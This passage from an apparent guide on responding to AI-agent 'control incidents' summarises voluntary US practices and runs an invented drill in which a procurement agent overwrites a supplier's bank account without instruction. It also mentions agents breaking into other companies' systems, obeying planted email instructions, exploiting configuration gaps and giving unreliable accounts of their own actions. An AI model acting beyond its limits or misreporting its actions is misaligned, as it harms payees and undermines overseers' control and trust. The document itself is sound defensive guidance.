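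The US government responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA.

The document defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and so breach limits that their operator set to define the task or preserve human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

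An incident is a cybersecurity incident if its target is a computer system or the information on it, and a control incident if its source is an AI system. One event can be both, as when a model under test breaks into another company's systems. But a control incident need not involve hacking, and the document gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example.

| Event | Likely classification |
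|---|---|
| A planted instruction in an email makes the agent change a bank account | Cybersecurity incident, because an attacker directed the agent |
| The agent changes a bank account without anyone's instruction | Control incident |
| The agent tries to do so, and the gateway refuses | Near-miss |
| A model under test breaks into another company's systems without instruction | Both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident |

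Some cases are harder to classify. A fraudulent invoice may list a false account number without telling the agent to change anything, in which case the attacker has deceived the agent but arguably not directed it. An NSA press release (2026) adds to the uncertainty by describing control incidents as having "real-world impacts", which the document's own definition does not require. A company would do better to use the document's definition because it also covers breaches that do no harm.

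The table below lists the practices by stage, with a possible use of each for the procurement agent:

| Stage | Practice | Use for the procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Narrow access, a short list of permitted connections and a fast way to stop the agent |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational and staff readiness | Severity levels, drills and a contact point for suppliers |
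| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Alerts on bank details, payments and refused requests |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Regular test alerts, and monitors the agent cannot change |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence | Copies of the records before anyone restarts the agent |
| Respond | 6. Mitigating and shutting down unwanted activity | Suspension, and a hold on waiting payments |
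| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Closing the gap and repeating the tests |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Calls to suppliers whose records or payments were wrong |
| Report | 9. Notifying government | A legal check of whether any reporting duty applies |
| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | A description of the fault for the vendor and other customers |

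NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notification to a government body, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange that helps others prevent the same problem.

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) sets out practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It says the practices are especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. It says only that they "may also apply" to deployers, but the NSA's press release strongly encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt them.

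Most of the ten recommendations apply in some form to an ordinary deployer. For example, the document advises designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes, as PocketOS's agent did. The advice to give agents clear written limits also applies, but a company should not rely on those limits alone.

Other advice makes sense mainly for AI developers. They have to prevent an agent from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a company that rents its agent normally doesn't have the weights. Single-use machines, which engineers discard after a task, are better suited to tests than to an agent that keeps vendor records for years, though the company could still use one to open email attachments.

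### A drill with the procurement agent

The recommended practices include drills. A good drill tests the people as well as the software. In the following invented example, a company runs the drill on a copy of its systems and doesn't warn the officer on duty.

The agent finds two records for the furniture supplier and merges them. The merged record keeps a bank account that the supplier no longer uses. The agent had no instruction to do this, either from an employee or in an email. Company policy requires approval for every change of bank details, but the gateway enforces this only for the tool that edits them. The vendor recently added a merge function, and the employee responsible for the tool approved the function without realising that it could overwrite an account number.

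| Minute | Action | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent merges the records, and the database logs a new account number | None |
| 2 | An alert reports a change of bank details without an approval number | Security officer on duty |
| 6 | The officer suspends the agent and cancels its tokens | Security officer on duty |
| 10 | Finance puts the agent's 46 waiting payments on hold and takes over urgent invoices | Financial controller |
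| 15 | An engineer copies the evidence before anyone restarts or updates the agent | Lead engineer |
| 25 | A search finds three earlier merges. They did no harm because both records had the same account number | Lead engineer |
| 35 | The refunds agent turns out to have copied the wrong number, so its owner blocks refunds to this supplier | Owner of the refunds agent |
| 45 | An employee calls the supplier on the confirmed number and checks the account | Head of accounts payable |
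| 60 | The group agrees on a severity level and leaves the agent switched off | Financial controller |

The company loses no money, because changing the account number cancels the earlier confirmation and the payment system refuses unconfirmed accounts. The event is still a control incident because the agent breached the approval policy. The three earlier merges were arguably near-misses. An alert for any use of a new function in its first month would have revealed the gap before this incident.

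In the first few minutes, nobody can know whether the agent acted without instruction or an attacker planted text in an email. The officer should stop the agent in either case and leave the classification until later. The engineer's copy of the evidence should include:

- the text the model received before the merge, and the agent's stored notes
- the sequence of tool calls, with the old and new values
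- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and gateway rules
- the credentials and approvals in use
- the database's own record of the change
- a list of who handled the evidence and when.

If the model's input contains no request to merge the records, that is evidence of a control incident. The agent's own explanation would be weak evidence, as it was at PocketOS. Investigators should also check that the copies match the originals. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could say only that it had found no sign of tampering.

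In the first hour, the company should tell its lawyer, the financial controller, the head of accounts payable, the owner of the refunds agent and the supplier. It should tell the agent's vendor soon afterwards, since other customers may have the same merge function. The lawyer decides whether the company has to notify an authority. It probably doesn't in this case, because no money or personal data left the company, but the lawyer should record the reason.

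The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend finding the underlying cause with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which applies the ideas behind STPA to a past incident. Investigators examine why each control failed to prevent the harm and what the people involved knew at the time. The employee who approved the merge function may have seen only a note about "tidier records". Kovrr observes that such investigations often trace the incident to a configuration decision by someone outside the security team. The remedy is then to change how the company reviews updates as well as fix the agent.

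The agent can restart when all of these conditions hold:

- The approval rule covers the account number itself, whichever tool changes it.
- A new test merges two records with different account numbers, and the change waits for approval. The eight existing tests also pass.
- Employees have corrected the vendor record and the refunds agent's copy.
- The agent has new credentials.
- The financial controller has read the findings and signed the restart.

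An employee then releases every payment again until the agent's record justifies restoring its autonomy, because the company approved an agent that could not change bank details alone. Johnson reports that the federal practices call for executives to be more closely involved in decisions to pause and restart. For an ordinary company, this makes more sense for restarting than for pausing, because requiring an executive's permission to stop the agent would cause delay when time matters most.

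A drill that goes badly is still useful, because it may reveal that the officer has no login for the gateway or that the controller's deputy cannot hold payments. SANS also asks whether companies have rehearsed handling two or more serious incidents in the same week. Such a rehearsal would show whether the plan depends too much on one engineer.

### Do the practices protect the victims?

The practices leave victims "dangerously exposed", according to the summary of Parnes's (2026) opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The complaint matters because several of the summer's incidents harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

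Some of the practices take these organisations into account. Practice 8 is about coordinating with affected parties, and the section on readiness recommends a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. A victim may notice a break-in first, and without such a channel its warning might go to a sales inbox. Practices 9 and 10, on telling the government and the public, could also help people who don't yet know that they are affected.

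But the criticism is fair in an important respect, because the practices are voluntary and address the organisation that runs the agent. A victim cannot use them to demand prompt notice, copies of the logs or compensation. The victim depends on the operator to detect the incident, admit it and share the evidence, even though that evidence could expose the operator to a lawsuit.

Binding US rules would fill only part of this gap. *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026) describes a planned federal rule that would require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review on November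 10. The reports would go to CISA, not to other victims. If an AI model broke into a power company, the company might have to report the attack even though only the model's developer could explain its cause.

How to divide responsibility among model developers, deployers and users also remains open. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying these responsibilities as an area for future work and proposes updating NIST's general incident response guidelines. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) already has an incident response framework that covers the responsibilities of providers and customers.

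Until the rules are clearer, companies can set some of these obligations by contract. The company with the procurement agent could require its vendor to report relevant incidents within a day, keep the logs and provide a contact who answers at night. The company should offer its suppliers similar terms, since its own agent could harm them. It can't sign a contract with every AI developer whose model might break into its systems, so its response plan should also cover break-ins by models from developers it has no contract with. SANS suggests deciding in advance whom to call, what to request and what the company would owe its own customers.

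### Retiring an agent

An unused agent can still be dangerous if its credentials work. The company may replace the procurement agent with a newer product, switch off the old one and forget that its service account can still make payments. Nobody would be watching the account's logs closely, so an attacker who found the credentials might use them for a long time before anyone noticed.

Saul's advice to catalogue an agent's access before an incident also helps when the agent is retired. His list includes service accounts, access keys, delegated authority and the trust that other services place in the agent. That trust is easy to miss. If the refunds agent has a rule to accept account numbers from the procurement agent, deleting the procurement agent's login does not remove the rule, and someone who later reused that agent's name might inherit the trust.

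The company could retire the agent in this order:

1. Stop new work by disconnecting the agent from the supplier mailbox, and finish or cancel the payments that are still waiting.
2. End the financial controller's delegation, cancel all tokens and delete the agent's accounts and keys, including those at the vendor.
3. Remove the agent from other systems' lists of trusted senders, and shut down any sub-agents and scheduled tasks.
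4. Save the logs and final configuration for as long as the company's rules require, and have the vendor delete its copies of company data.
5. Mark the agent as retired in the agent register, with the date and the name of the person who checked the work.

The register should keep the old agent's entry because someone may discover a wrong payment months later, and investigators will need to know which agent made it. Suppliers will also keep writing to the old agent's address, so an employee or the new agent has to read that mailbox.

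The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running. The gateway has to refuse any agent marked "retired", even though its entry is still in the register. Security staff can test this by trying each of the agent's old credentials on the day of retirement and again a month later, in case someone has restored an account from a backup.
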